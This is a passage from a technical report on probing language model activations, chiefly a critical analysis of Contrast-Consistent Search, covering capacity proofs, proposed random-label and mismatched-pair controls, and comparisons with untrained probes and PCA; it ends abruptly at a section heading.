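
Unlike Pimentel and colleagues, Hewitt and colleagues conclude from the data-processing inequality that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property, and argue that researchers should therefore state it openly and justify it.

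They also found a flaw in how researchers estimate gain. If a representation held only the parts of speech that a word's identity does not settle, a probe on it would do worse than one on plain word vectors, because most words are unambiguous. The estimated gain would then be negative. In their solution, conditional probing, one probe receives the word vector together with the activation, and the other receives the word vector together with a string of zeros. Comparing the two shows what the activation adds to the word vector, without penalizing the activation for information it lacks.

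Conditional probing helps with the dispute over ELMo's layers. With linear probes and simple subtraction, the first layer provides 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond the word embeddings, and the second layer provides 0.16. With conditional probing the figures are 0.22 and 0.20, so the first layer's lead shrinks by half, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that part of the lead came from word identity. For dependency labels the lead falls less, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. In RoBERTa, information about part of speech appears to fade in later layers when measured by simple subtraction. Conditional probing shows that the information that fades was mostly in the input vectors already, while information from context lasts much deeper into the network.

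However, usable information does not solve the problem of memorization. It depends on the best rule in the probe family, regardless of how many examples a probe needs to find that rule. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned most of the random tags from ELMo's first layer, so the activations contain a lot of information usable by linear probes about tags that the network cannot have represented.

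### Information for an observer with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the observer's data as well. Their observer starts with prior beliefs and updates them on N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the observer's expected loss without the representation minus the expected loss with it, both after those N examples.

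This quantity can be negative. Suppose the label and the representation are independent fair coin tosses. An observer who wrongly believes that the two match with probability 2/3 has an average loss of 1.085 bits with the representation and 1 bit without it. The representation is therefore worth −0.085 bits until the observer has seen enough examples to correct the belief.

Processing can help such an observer by making the property easier to learn from few examples. As the data grow without limit, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the observer's possible beliefs include the true probabilities. Otherwise it approaches usable information. Pimentel and Cotterell acknowledge that pretrained representations would be pointless with unlimited data and computation, so they look at how quickly Bayesian mutual information rises as data are added.

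They plotted these curves for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, from a single labelled example up to each language's whole dataset. In English, information was easiest to extract from ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was roughly level with fastText on part of speech. Random word vectors were much harder to learn from, but with enough English data they came close to fastText, as expected if both kinds of vector identify the word. On English dependency labels with very little data, the values were negative for BERT and similar models but positive for fastText. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that a probe overfits when it is trained on only a few examples and each input contains thousands of numbers.

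Although the method is called Bayesian, Pimentel and Cotterell could not average over all plausible weights. They used the single most probable setting, which amounts to training an ordinary MLP with a penalty on large weights. Their curves therefore show much the same thing as the learning curves behind the online code. They prefer their measure because it levels off as the dataset grows, while codelength keeps increasing. But if the probe is flexible enough, their measure levels off at the mutual information, which is the same for every representation that preserves the sentence. It can therefore distinguish such representations only before that point, and the result can depend on the number of examples and the prior.

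### Two meanings of "represents"

The disagreement is over whether a network represents a property when someone could recover it in principle, or only when it is easy to recover. It is not over the mathematics. Pimentel and colleagues themselves urged researchers to define ease of extraction precisely, and the 2021 framework was an attempt to do so. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) names the two ideas separately. A representation encodes a property if the two share more than some minimum amount of mutual information. The property is decodable if some rule in a chosen family can predict it within a chosen margin of error.

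If representing truth only means holding information about it, then even an untrained network can represent truth. The wording of the sentence "The ten-thousandth digit of π is 7" determines whether it is true, so any activations that preserve the sentence hold complete information about its truth. The claim that a language model represents truth is therefore informative about the model only if it means that truth is easy to recover from the activations. Judging ease requires a standard, such as a family of probes, an amount of data or a baseline. Ease of recovery also doesn't determine which property a probe trained without labels has found, because several properties may be equally easy to recover.

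## Random labels for a probe that is trained on none: proofs and capacity counts

Hewitt and Liang's control task replaces the labels in a probe's training data with random ones. CCS training has no labels to replace, but the trained probe still sorts the questions into a "Yes" group and a "No" group. The closest equivalent is therefore to ask whether the probe could have achieved the same loss with a random sorting, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that in principle it could.

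### Any yes-or-no feature can reach a perfect loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be whether the right answer is "Yes", whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin toss. Now take a probe that outputs p⁺ = h(q) for the "Yes" half of the pair and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) for the "No" half. Putting these values into the CCS formulas gives:

- consistency loss = (h(q) + 1 − h(q) − 1)² = 0
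- confidence loss = (the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q))² = 0, because one of the two is always 0
- averaged prediction = (h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q)))/2 = h(q)

Both losses are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero, and the probe's answers are exactly h. This completes the proof of the first theorem. Answers chosen by a coin toss for each question can reach the same loss as the true answers, so the loss can't distinguish the two if the probe can compute anything.

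The second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Farquhar and colleagues showed that anyone can change such a probe's answers to any other set of answers without changing its loss. For each question whose answer should change, they replace both probabilities with one minus their value. Here is one pair before and after:

| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Symmetric confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction |
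|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| After | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The answer changes from "Yes" to "No" and the loss stays at 0.05. The proof needs the symmetric confidence loss, because the original confidence loss would fall from 0.09 to 0.04 in this example. Sign ambiguity is the special case in which all the answers flip together, which gives two sets of answers with the same loss. Under the theorem, each answer can flip separately, so N questions have 2^N such sets.

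Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems show such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them.

The first gap matters a great deal for new questions. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 if the question mentions an animal and −1 if it does not. The number is the same in both halves of a pair, so a weighted sum cannot use it to give one half a high probability and the other a low one. The probe needs a number that combines whether the question mentions an animal with whether the text ends in "Yes". The truth of the text similarly depends on both the right answer and the final word. Language models plausibly learn to compute this combination for truth. It is less obvious that they would do so for animals, although Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with random words in prompts suggest that they also encode some unlikely combinations.

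However, a linear probe may fit the training questions even if the network computes no such combination. If the activations have enough dimensions, the probe can memorize a side for each question.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

The following calculation is original to this report. It concerns when a linear probe can bring the CCS loss close to zero on its training pairs for an arbitrary labelling, meaning any assignment of "Yes" or "No" to each question.

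Suppose we have N pairs of centred activations, (x₁⁺, x₁⁻) to (x_N⁺, x_N⁻), where each activation has d numbers. The probe outputs σ(θ·x + b), where θ·x is the sum of the activation's numbers weighted by θ, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any total to a number between 0 and 1.

1. The averaged prediction is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since σ always increases, this happens exactly when θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive. The bias cancels, so it has no effect on the answers.
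2. Centring makes the "Yes" activations sum to zero and the "No" activations sum to zero. The N values of θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) therefore also sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive or all be negative. No linear probe can answer "Yes" to every training question or "No" to every one.
3. Assume that these two sums are the only linear relations among the 2N activations. The activations then span 2N − 2 dimensions, which is possible only if 2N − 2 ≤ d. In that case some θ gives the 2N totals any values we like, as long as the totals in each half sum to zero.
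4. Take a labelling with m questions labelled "Yes", where m is neither 0 nor N. Choose θ so that the "Yes" half of each of these questions has a total of 1/m, and the "Yes" half of every other question has −1/(N − m). Give each "No" half the opposite total and set b to 0. Both halves now sum to zero, and every question falls on its assigned side.
5. Opposite totals give probabilities that sum to exactly one, so the consistency loss is zero. Multiplying θ by a larger and larger number pushes all the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the confidence loss also approaches zero.

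For example, if three questions are labelled "Yes", "Yes" and "No", the totals for the "Yes" halves are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Multiplying them by ten gives 5, 5 and −10, and the probabilities are then 0.993, 0.993 and 0.00005. The loss on every pair is below 0.00005. The same argument works for both versions of the confidence loss.

The largest number of pairs this covers is (d + 2)/2:

| Numbers per activation | Example | Pairs covered | Labellings that can approach zero loss |
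|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | T5-11B | 513 | 2^513 − 2, or about 10^154 |
| 4,096 | GPT-J | 2,049 | 2^2049 − 2, or about 10^617 |

For most datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions. If they had used one prompt per question, they would have had 600 pairs, and a probe on GPT-J could have fitted every labelling except the two constant ones.

The consistency loss does little to narrow the choice here. Schouten and Bloem point out that with no bias, perfect consistency requires θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) = 0 for every pair. For 600 centred pairs, this gives 599 independent conditions and leaves 3,497 of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. In 2,898 of these, the probe gives 0.5 to every training text. Schouten and Bloem note that this can easily happen when there are fewer activations than dimensions. The other 599 dimensions are enough to produce any labelling that is not constant.

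### More data and smaller weights

Beyond (d + 2)/2 pairs, some labellings become impossible to fit. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that if activations point in random directions, about half of all labellings can approach zero loss when the number of pairs, N, equals d. For large d, the share drops from almost all to almost none within a narrow range around that point. For T5-11B, d is 1,024, so a fit is guaranteed for every labelling only up to 513 pairs, but a probe trained on 600 pairs could still fit almost any labelling.

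Burns and colleagues usually trained on all their prompts at once. With about nine prompts per question, they had roughly 5,400 pairs, which is more than the number of dimensions in either model's activations. If these pairs were unrelated, the probe could fit almost none of their random labellings. But nine wordings of the same question probably have similar activations, so a random labelling that gives all nine the same label would be easier to fit. The true capacity is between the counts for 600 and 5,400 pairs.

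Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on very few pairs with a single prompt, and it often did well on the test questions, sometimes even with a single pair. Eight pairs have 254 labellings that are not constant, and on activations with 1,024 numbers a linear probe could bring the loss close to zero for every one of them. The loss cannot distinguish the right solution from so many equally good ones, so something else must have favoured it, such as the starting weights, the training procedure or the prominence of truth in the activations.

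The size of the weights probably influences which labelling the probe learns. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow, and some labellings need much larger weights than others. A probability of 0.9 requires a logit of about 2.2. If a prominent feature moves the activations by 1 in opposite directions, a θ of length 2.2 is enough. If the probe has to rely on differences of 0.01, θ must have a length of 220. Weight decay penalizes the squared length, so it would penalize the second solution 10,000 times as much. It therefore favours prominent features over memorized labels, but it does not favour truth over other prominent features.

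Farquhar and colleagues used no weight decay, but they stopped training after 1,000 steps. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, they used a learning rate of 0.001. Their training algorithm, AdamW, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no probe weight could move much further than 1 from its starting value. Such limits on training can rule out some solutions that the capacity count allows.

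Researchers could also reduce the number of dimensions. If they kept only the ten directions in which activations vary most, the guarantee would cover only six pairs, and a probe trained on 600 pairs could fit almost no random labelling. But this would again favour prominent features, and it would remove truth if truth accounted for little of the variation.

Lopsided labellings also require larger weights. If 480 of 600 questions are labelled "Yes" and each has a total of 2.2, the other 120 must average −8.8, because the totals sum to zero. The bias does not solve this, because it helps one half of each pair and hurts the other. No weights can fit the constant labelling, which is the extreme case.

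CCS can lose accuracy at separating true from false texts when the correct labels are unbalanced. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* tested CCS on film reviews from IMDB and on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell considerably once the split reached 20/80 on IMDB and 10/90 on RTE, partly because centring can move a true text to the false side. A constant labelling is correct on some datasets, so CCS's inability to reproduce one is not a safeguard against bad solutions.

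### Forcing the probe to fit random labels

The capacity count suggests two controls for CCS. Nobody seems to have published either, so both are proposals.

In the first control, the researcher trains a second linear probe on random labels. The researcher tosses a coin for each training question to decide whether the probe should give the "Yes" half a high probability and the "No" half a low one, or the reverse. The researcher then compares this probe's CCS loss with that of the ordinary CCS probe.

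Comparing the two probes' losses on the training pairs would be misleading. With 600 pairs and 4,096 numbers per activation, both probes can get their loss arbitrarily close to zero whether or not the network represents truth, so the losses would be nearly equal even if the CCS probe had found a real feature.

With more data, the comparison has the opposite problem. In ordinary probing, researchers fix both the real and the random labels before training, whereas CCS training selects a labelling that gives a low loss. Even if the activations were pure noise, the best possible labelling would fit them better than one drawn at random, so the CCS probe would have the lower training loss without having found anything.

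Both problems disappear on new pairs, since neither probe could have adapted to them. Selectivity then becomes a difference in loss:

selectivity = held-out loss of the control probe − held-out loss of the CCS probe.

Selectivity here is the control loss minus the loss on the real task, because a lower loss is better. Zhu and Rudzicz used the same order when they measured selectivity in cross-entropy. The calculation needs no labels for the test questions. It also does not depend on which group the researcher calls true, because reversing a probe does not change its symmetric loss.

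Two reference values help in interpreting the result. A probe that ignores its input does best by assigning 0.4 to everything (or, with the symmetric loss, 0.6), which gives a loss of (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² + 0.4² = 0.2. A probe that has memorized its training questions might instead give each member of a new pair a probability near 0 or 1, independently of the other member. In about half of the new pairs, both probabilities will then be near 0 or both near 1, for a loss of about 1 each. The average symmetric loss will be about 0.5, so memorization can do worse than ignoring the activations.

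We should expect the forced probe to have a high held-out loss, much as Huq and colleagues could expect chance accuracy from shuffled labels. A high loss does not show how much the probe could memorize. The control is informative when the loss is low. Each pair of activations has a part that its two halves share and a part that differs between them. If the shared part is very small after centring, the two halves are nearly opposite, and almost any direction will give them probabilities that sum to one. The forced probe will then also be coherent on new pairs, so a CCS probe's coherence will not be evidence that it found a special feature.

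The random labels should also resemble the CCS probe's own labelling in other respects. If CCS assigns 70% of the questions to one group, a control with an even split is easier to fit, because it does not need lopsided totals. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in an experiment that uses labelled data to estimate directions in a model's activations that correspond to answer options. The control shuffles the options separately for each training example and repeats the whole estimation. The shuffled data connected more options with one another than the real data did, and the paper reports that its control does not remove this difference.

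A version closer to Hewitt and Liang's control task would give each question one random label for all its prompts, train the probe on some of the prompts and test it on the others. The question would play the role that the word type played in their experiments, and a memorized label would carry over to the test. This would measure how well a probe can recognize a question in a new wording. It would matter only for studies that train and test on the same questions, whereas Burns and colleagues used different questions for each.

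### Training on mismatched pairs

The second control leaves the CCS procedure unchanged and breaks up the pairs. The researcher combines the "Yes" half of one question with the "No" half of another:

- "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- "Is Paris in Spain? No"

Both of these texts are true, so a probe that reads truth gives both a high probability and incurs a loss. If the right answers are evenly split between "Yes" and "No", the two texts are both true or both false in half of the mismatched pairs, and the probe incurs a loss on each. A feature that depends on the question should therefore no longer help much.

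Mismatched pairs are a fairer control than forced labels in one respect, because training again chooses the labelling to minimize the loss. If there are too many pairs to memorize, even the training losses can be compared. But the capacity count is the same as for real pairs, because mismatching rearranges the same 2N activations and each half still sums to zero. With up to (d + 2)/2 pairs, the training loss can approach zero for mismatched pairs too, so the researcher again has to compare losses on new pairs. Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, so the control would need ten runs too.

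These are the symmetric losses to expect from four idealized probes that were all trained on matched pairs. All except the last give only probabilities near 0 or 1, and "Yes" and "No" are equally common:

| What the probe does | Training pairs | New matched pairs | New mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads whether the text is true | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reads whether a typical person would agree with the text | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
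| Has memorized a random labelling | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives 0.4 to everything | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The loss on new matched pairs distinguishes a real feature from memorization, which the training loss does not do. A probe trained on mismatched pairs should have a loss near 0.5 on new mismatched pairs if it memorizes, and closer to 0.2 if regularization prevents memorization. A CCS probe that has found a perfectly coherent feature would therefore have a selectivity of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

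The control probe should also be tested on new pairs that are mismatched. The confidence loss still rewards large differences between activations, so the control probe may learn a prominent feature that happens to be truth, even from mismatched pairs. It would then score as well as the CCS probe on matched pairs, and the selectivity would be near zero even though both probes had found a real feature.

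Like CCS itself, the control depends on the balance of correct answers. If a share r of them are "Yes", a truth probe that still classifies every text correctly is coherent on r² + (1 − r)² of the mismatched pairs, which is 50% for an even split and 82% when nine answers in ten are "Yes". In the second case, the truth probe's loss on mismatched pairs would be 0.18, below the 0.2 of a probe that ignores its input, so a low loss would no longer indicate memorization. Checking the balance requires labels.

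*Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* (Emmons, 2023) argues that CCS owes almost all of its accuracy to the contrast pairs. If so, mismatching the pairs should sharply reduce accuracy. That result would confirm that the pairs matter, but not that the consistency loss does, because other methods that use the same pairs would lose accuracy too.

### What a successful control leaves open

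The first two rows of the table are identical, so a probe that reads what a typical person would agree with passes both controls with the best possible selectivity. Larger test sets do not help, because this feature is just as coherent on new questions. The controls can show that the probe found a pattern extending beyond its training pairs, but they cannot identify the pattern.

Hewitt and Liang's selectivity also does not distinguish the intended feature from an unintended one, but this is less of a problem for probes trained on labels, because researchers can add labeled cases that separate the two.

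Even the evidence against memorization covers only new pairs like those in training. *Still no lie detector for language models* found that CCS and a method that trains probes on labels both fail to generalize in very basic ways. A probe could pass both controls because it is coherent on new questions from its own dataset, yet fail once someone rewrites the questions.

The closest published control changes the meaning of the texts but keeps their pairing. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to harmful statements and their harmless opposites in 16 language models. In one dataset, the two statements differ only by the word "not". For the control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so "This is not safe" would become "This is ttt safe".

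An index of how strongly a probe contradicts itself rises when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. In the larger models, the index differed by an average of 0.322 between the datasets with "not" and with "ttt", but by only 0.073 between the dataset with "not" and one that also included opposites in other words. The probes therefore responded to the negation much more than to the choice of wording. They could not have separated harmful from harmless statements just by detecting "not", which would give an accuracy of about 53%, since the word appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the harmless ones.

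This experiment tests whether the probe responds to a particular change in meaning. Such a test can help identify the feature that a CCS probe reads, if the researcher already has a candidate in mind and can change it separately from truth. The experiment does not test memorization, because Sadiekh and colleagues neither forced random labels on the probe nor mismatched the "Yes" and "No" halves.

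## Comparisons with untrained probes, repeated runs and altered losses

Researchers have tested CCS by measuring how well probes do before any training, repeating the training from different starting weights, and altering the loss. These comparisons need no control labels and are simpler than forced labels or mismatched pairs, which nobody seems to have tried on CCS.

### Untrained probes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) measured the accuracy of untrained CCS probes, which had only their random initial weights. He tested them on GPT-J and UnifiedQA, a version of T5-11B further trained to answer questions, and kept only the datasets on which a linear probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, the untrained probes averaged about 75%. Trained CCS probes did better, but Roger argues that researchers should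 compare their accuracy with this figure rather than with 50%.

Sign ambiguity accounts for a little of the 75%. When researchers score both readings of a probe on the test set and keep the better one, even a probe that answers by coin toss beats 50% on average. On n questions, its share of right answers has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and a normally distributed quantity lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. The expected score is therefore

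0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5/√n = 0.5 + 0.4/√n,

which is 54% for 100 questions and 51.3% for 1,000. A coin-tossing probe would average 75% only on a test set of about three questions. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, avoid even this small boost by using statements joined with "and" to settle the sign without labels.

The untrained probes must therefore pick up truth, or something correlated with it, from the activations. A simple model shows how a random direction can do this. A CCS probe's answers depend only on the difference between the two activations in each pair. Suppose truth shifts every difference by a distance a along one direction, forwards if the right answer is "Yes" and backwards if it is "No". Everything else adds noise with a total variance of V, spread over many directions. A random direction catches a little of the truth and a little of the noise,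 and its average accuracy with the better sign is

0.5 + arctan(a/√V)/π.

If truth accounts for half of the variation in the differences, a equals √V and the accuracy is 75%. The accuracy falls to 60% if truth accounts for a tenth of the variation, and to 53% if it accounts for a hundredth. In this model, the accuracy of untrained probes measures how prominent truth is after the researcher has paired and centred the activations.

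Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, replied in a comment on Roger's post that going from 75% to 95% is still a large improvement, because it cuts the error fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Burns also doubted that random probes do this well on most models and datasets. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) supports that doubt but also shows a much smaller advantage for CCS. The table gives average accuracies over five datasets, in percent. The PCA column is for principal component analysis, which has no consistency loss.

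| Activations from | Untrained | CCS | PCA | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 86.7 |

On average, CCS cuts the untrained probes' error by only a fifth, from 36.1% to 28.9%, and on GPT-Neo it does slightly worse than no training. Measured from an error of 50%, CCS closes 57% of the gap to a probe trained with labels, but measured from the untrained probes' error, it closes less than a third.

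Recent studies still tend to omit the untrained-probe baseline. Sadiekh and colleagues, who replaced "not" with "ttt", analysed only layers on which CCS separated harmful from harmless statements with an accuracy of at least 62.5%. This threshold is slightly below the average accuracy of untrained probes in the table. The texts and most of the models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but some layers might have met the threshold even with an untrained probe. The "ttt" control cannot replace the missing baseline, because an untrained probe could also respond to a negation if the negation strongly affects the activations.

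In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CCS on TruthfulQA with two sizes of GPT-2 and two newer models. They report how often a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. CCS reached 0.54 on GPT-2, 0.80 on Qwen2-7B and 0.85 on Mistral-7B, while probes trained with labels reached 0.80, 0.94 and 0.92, respectively. The CCS results on the two larger models are respectable, but without untrained probes for comparison, we can't tell how much the training contributed.

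### Twenty perpendicular probes

Roger also trained CCS probes one after another, requiring each new probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This procedure, called recursive CCS, was Nora Belrose's idea. With all datasets combined, average accuracy fell only slightly over twenty probes, especially on UnifiedQA. Roger concluded that there are at least twenty truth-like directions using completely different information, and that it might be hard to find the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs.

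Burns was more interested in how many of these probes behave differently. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many planes can separate them, and probes with perpendicular directions may sort the statements the same way.

Another commenter, Alex Mennen, gave an example of this. Suppose every number in the activation equals the same quantity plus a tiny amount of independent noise. If one probe reads only the first number and another reads only the second, their directions are perpendicular, but they give almost identical answers. Perpendicular probes use different information only if the numbers they read vary independently, and the numbers in a language model's activations do not.

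Comparing the probes' answers would show whether Burns is right about a given dataset. Roger reports accuracies and not agreement, but two highly accurate probes can't disagree often. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was right 92% of the time and the second 91%, so they disagree on at most 17% of the questions, even if they never make the same mistake. Burns is therefore largely right about these datasets.

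Roger's worry still applies to questions that people get wrong or cannot answer. Two probes that agree on ordinary benchmark questions might disagree on these if one tracks truth and the other what people tend to believe. Neither the number of perpendicular probes nor their benchmark accuracy shows how often that would happen.

### Removing the difference between the averages

In a further experiment, Roger used labels to compute the average activations of true and false texts, then removed the direction from one average to the other. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%. By contrast, removing the direction that CCS had found lowered the next probe's accuracy by only one point on UnifiedQA. Roger concluded that a single direction contains all the information about truth that a linear probe can read, and that CCS does not find it. Burns took the result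 as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature in the functional sense.

The drop to 50% is weak evidence for either conclusion, because it is almost inevitable once the direction is removed. True and false texts then have the same average activation, so any linear probe's scores also have the same average in both groups. The usual losses for probes trained with labels are convex, so varying the scores around that average can't lower the expected loss within a group. A probe that gives every text the same score therefore achieves the lowest training loss. This holds however many directions carry information about truth. One commenter simulated data in which two separate numbers each predicted the label, and linear classifiers failed there too after the difference between the averages was removed. Roger pointed out in reply that a linear rule can still beat chance when outliers distort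 the averages.

Cho and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments. Erasing one direction reduced detection of correct answers to chance in all five models they tested, but they note that this result is consistent with either a one-dimensional or an eight-dimensional mechanism. To estimate the number of dimensions, they swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers and checked whether the prediction flipped. The swaps worked best with one to five dimensions, depending on the model.

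The difference between the two removals is still informative about CCS. Suppose one number in the activation is t + n and another is n, where t is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and n is noise unrelated to t. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves t. Removing that probe's direction leaves the sum of the two numbers, t + 2n, from which another probe can still predict truth, though less reliably. The averages of true and false texts differ only in the first number, and removing that number leaves n, which is unrelated to truth.

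A probe trained to separate true from false therefore need not find the direction whose removal would erase the difference. Roger notes that removing the direction found by logistic regression, the standard linear probe with labels, leaves about as much behind as removing the one found by CCS. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction along which a network represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the one that reads it, although the two must be closely aligned if both vectors have lengths near 1. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) also found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best one for changing the model's behaviour. The best direction for changing behaviour was closer to the difference between the averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and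 concept.

### Coherence on new pairs

If a CCS probe has found a truth-like feature, the probabilities it gives to the two halves of a pair should sum to one even on pairs it was not trained on. A probe that gives every text the same probability p has an original CCS loss of (2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1. The lowest this can be is 0.2, at p = 0.4, which makes 0.2 a natural baseline. Roger found that CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on test pairs, and that they often confidently called both halves of a pair true, or both false. Burns and colleagues had published a figure in which the predictions looked confident and coherent, but it showed training pairs. Burns acknowledged that they had failed to mention this in the paper.

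A probe with a loss above 0.2 can still be accurate. If all of a probe's outputs are near 0 or 1, a pair on which both are near 1 has a loss of about 2, and a pair on which both are near 0 has a loss of about 1. If these two mistakes are equally common, a probe that is coherent and correct on 85% of pairs and contradicts itself on the rest would have an average loss of 0.225. It could still be about 92% accurate, since small differences between its two outputs would give the right answer on around half of the contradictory pairs. Smaller weights would make this probe less confident and could lower its loss without changing any of its answers. The loss therefore reflects overconfidence as well as the quality of the direction. Consistent with this, Roger found that removing weight decay made the test loss much worse but reduced accuracy only somewhat.

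Burns did not consider the distinction between training and test data essential for CCS. The method needs no labels, so researchers can include the questions they want answered in the training data. This is a good defence of the accuracy figures, because the probe never sees the labels, even for training questions. But a probe with enough dimensions can be coherent on its training pairs whatever the network represents, so its coherence on those pairs is not evidence of what the network represents.

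Fry and colleagues go further and suggest no longer treating CCS outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more confident outputs than the probe on its decoder, but it was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

### Different starting weights

CCS can also find different directions from the same activations, depending on its random starting weights. Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss, but Farquhar and colleagues ran CCS fifty times and reported every run to test how robust the method is. For Chinchilla, principal component analysis and a standard clustering method often did as well as CCS and varied less from run to run.

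The most detailed results come from Schouten and Bloem, who trained CCS with thirty random seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. Each text ended with an answer and a full stop, and they trained separate probes on the activations at these two tokens. These are the accuracies at the full stop, in percent:

| Dataset | CCS: lowest | CCS: median | CCS: highest | PCA | Eigenproblem |
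|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92 | 92 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities and their countries | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 92 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 48 | 93 | 94 | 86 | 89 |
| SNLI | 81 | 85 | 93 | 81 | 87 |
| COPA | 47 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 45 | 57 | 68 | 58 | 58 |

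Some scores are below 50%, so they do not include the boost from choosing the better sign on the test set. On the first five datasets, the seed hardly matters. On EntailmentBank, which tests whether a conclusion follows from given facts, most runs do well but at least one fails completely. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the spread is much wider at the answer token, where accuracy ranges from 49% to 90%. The ranges may understate the variation, because elsewhere in the same paper IMDB has a standard deviation of 7 points at the full stop, which accuracies between 87% and 89% could not produce.

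Probes trained with labels also vary between runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trains 100 of them with different seeds and keeps the one with the lowest loss on validation data. That loss is low when the probe gives high probabilities to the right answers. The CCS loss is low whenever the probe's answers are confident and coherent, even if they are wrong, so keeping the CCS run with the lowest loss may stabilize the result without making it more accurate.

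### CCS against principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues also applied it to the differences between the two activations in each pair, and answered "Yes" or "No" according to which side of zero a difference fell on along this direction. This method has no consistency loss and no random starting weights. In their experiments its accuracy averaged 69.2%, against 71.2% for CCS. Another method, which looks for a direction that splits the differences into two clusters, averaged 69.8%. Emmons's argument about the contrast pairs rests on these figures, which put the simpler methods at 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy.

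The percentages make the simpler methods look a little better than they are, because random guessing would recover 70% of CCS's accuracy by the same calculation. Counting only accuracy above 50%, PCA recovers 91% of CCS's. PCA is still close to CCS by this measure, and in Fry and colleagues' experiments it was two points ahead on average. However, the gap varied widely between models. CCS led by nearly 8 points on UnifiedQA's decoder and trailed by nearly 9 on DeBERTa.

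CCS and PCA also find different directions. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Fry and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 0.78 between CCS probes from different runs, 0.17 between CCS and PCA, and 0.02 between CCS and random directions. But as Mennen's example shows, probes with very different directions can still give the same answers.

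Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers directly. If two methods with accuracies A and B made their mistakes independently, they would agree on a share

AB + (1 − A)(1 − B)

of the questions. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this in every case tested. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency loss does little.

I would give this less weight. More agreement than the formula predicts does not show that two methods read the same feature, because it can also occur when some questions are harder than others. Suppose both methods answer every question in the easy half of a dataset correctly and guess independently on the hard half. Each is 75% accurate, so the formula predicts agreement on 62.5% of the questions, but they actually agree on 75%.

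Schouten and Bloem's results at the full stop are the clearest evidence that CCS and PCA can perform very differently. On number comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, PCA's first direction scores close to chance, while CCS scores at least 92%. PCA does find directions that separate true from false, but they rank lower. The second direction scores 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth scores 94% on number comparisons. At the answer token, the first direction is enough on all three datasets, so whether prominence alone is enough to find the right answers depends on which token the researcher reads.

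### Dropping one part of the loss

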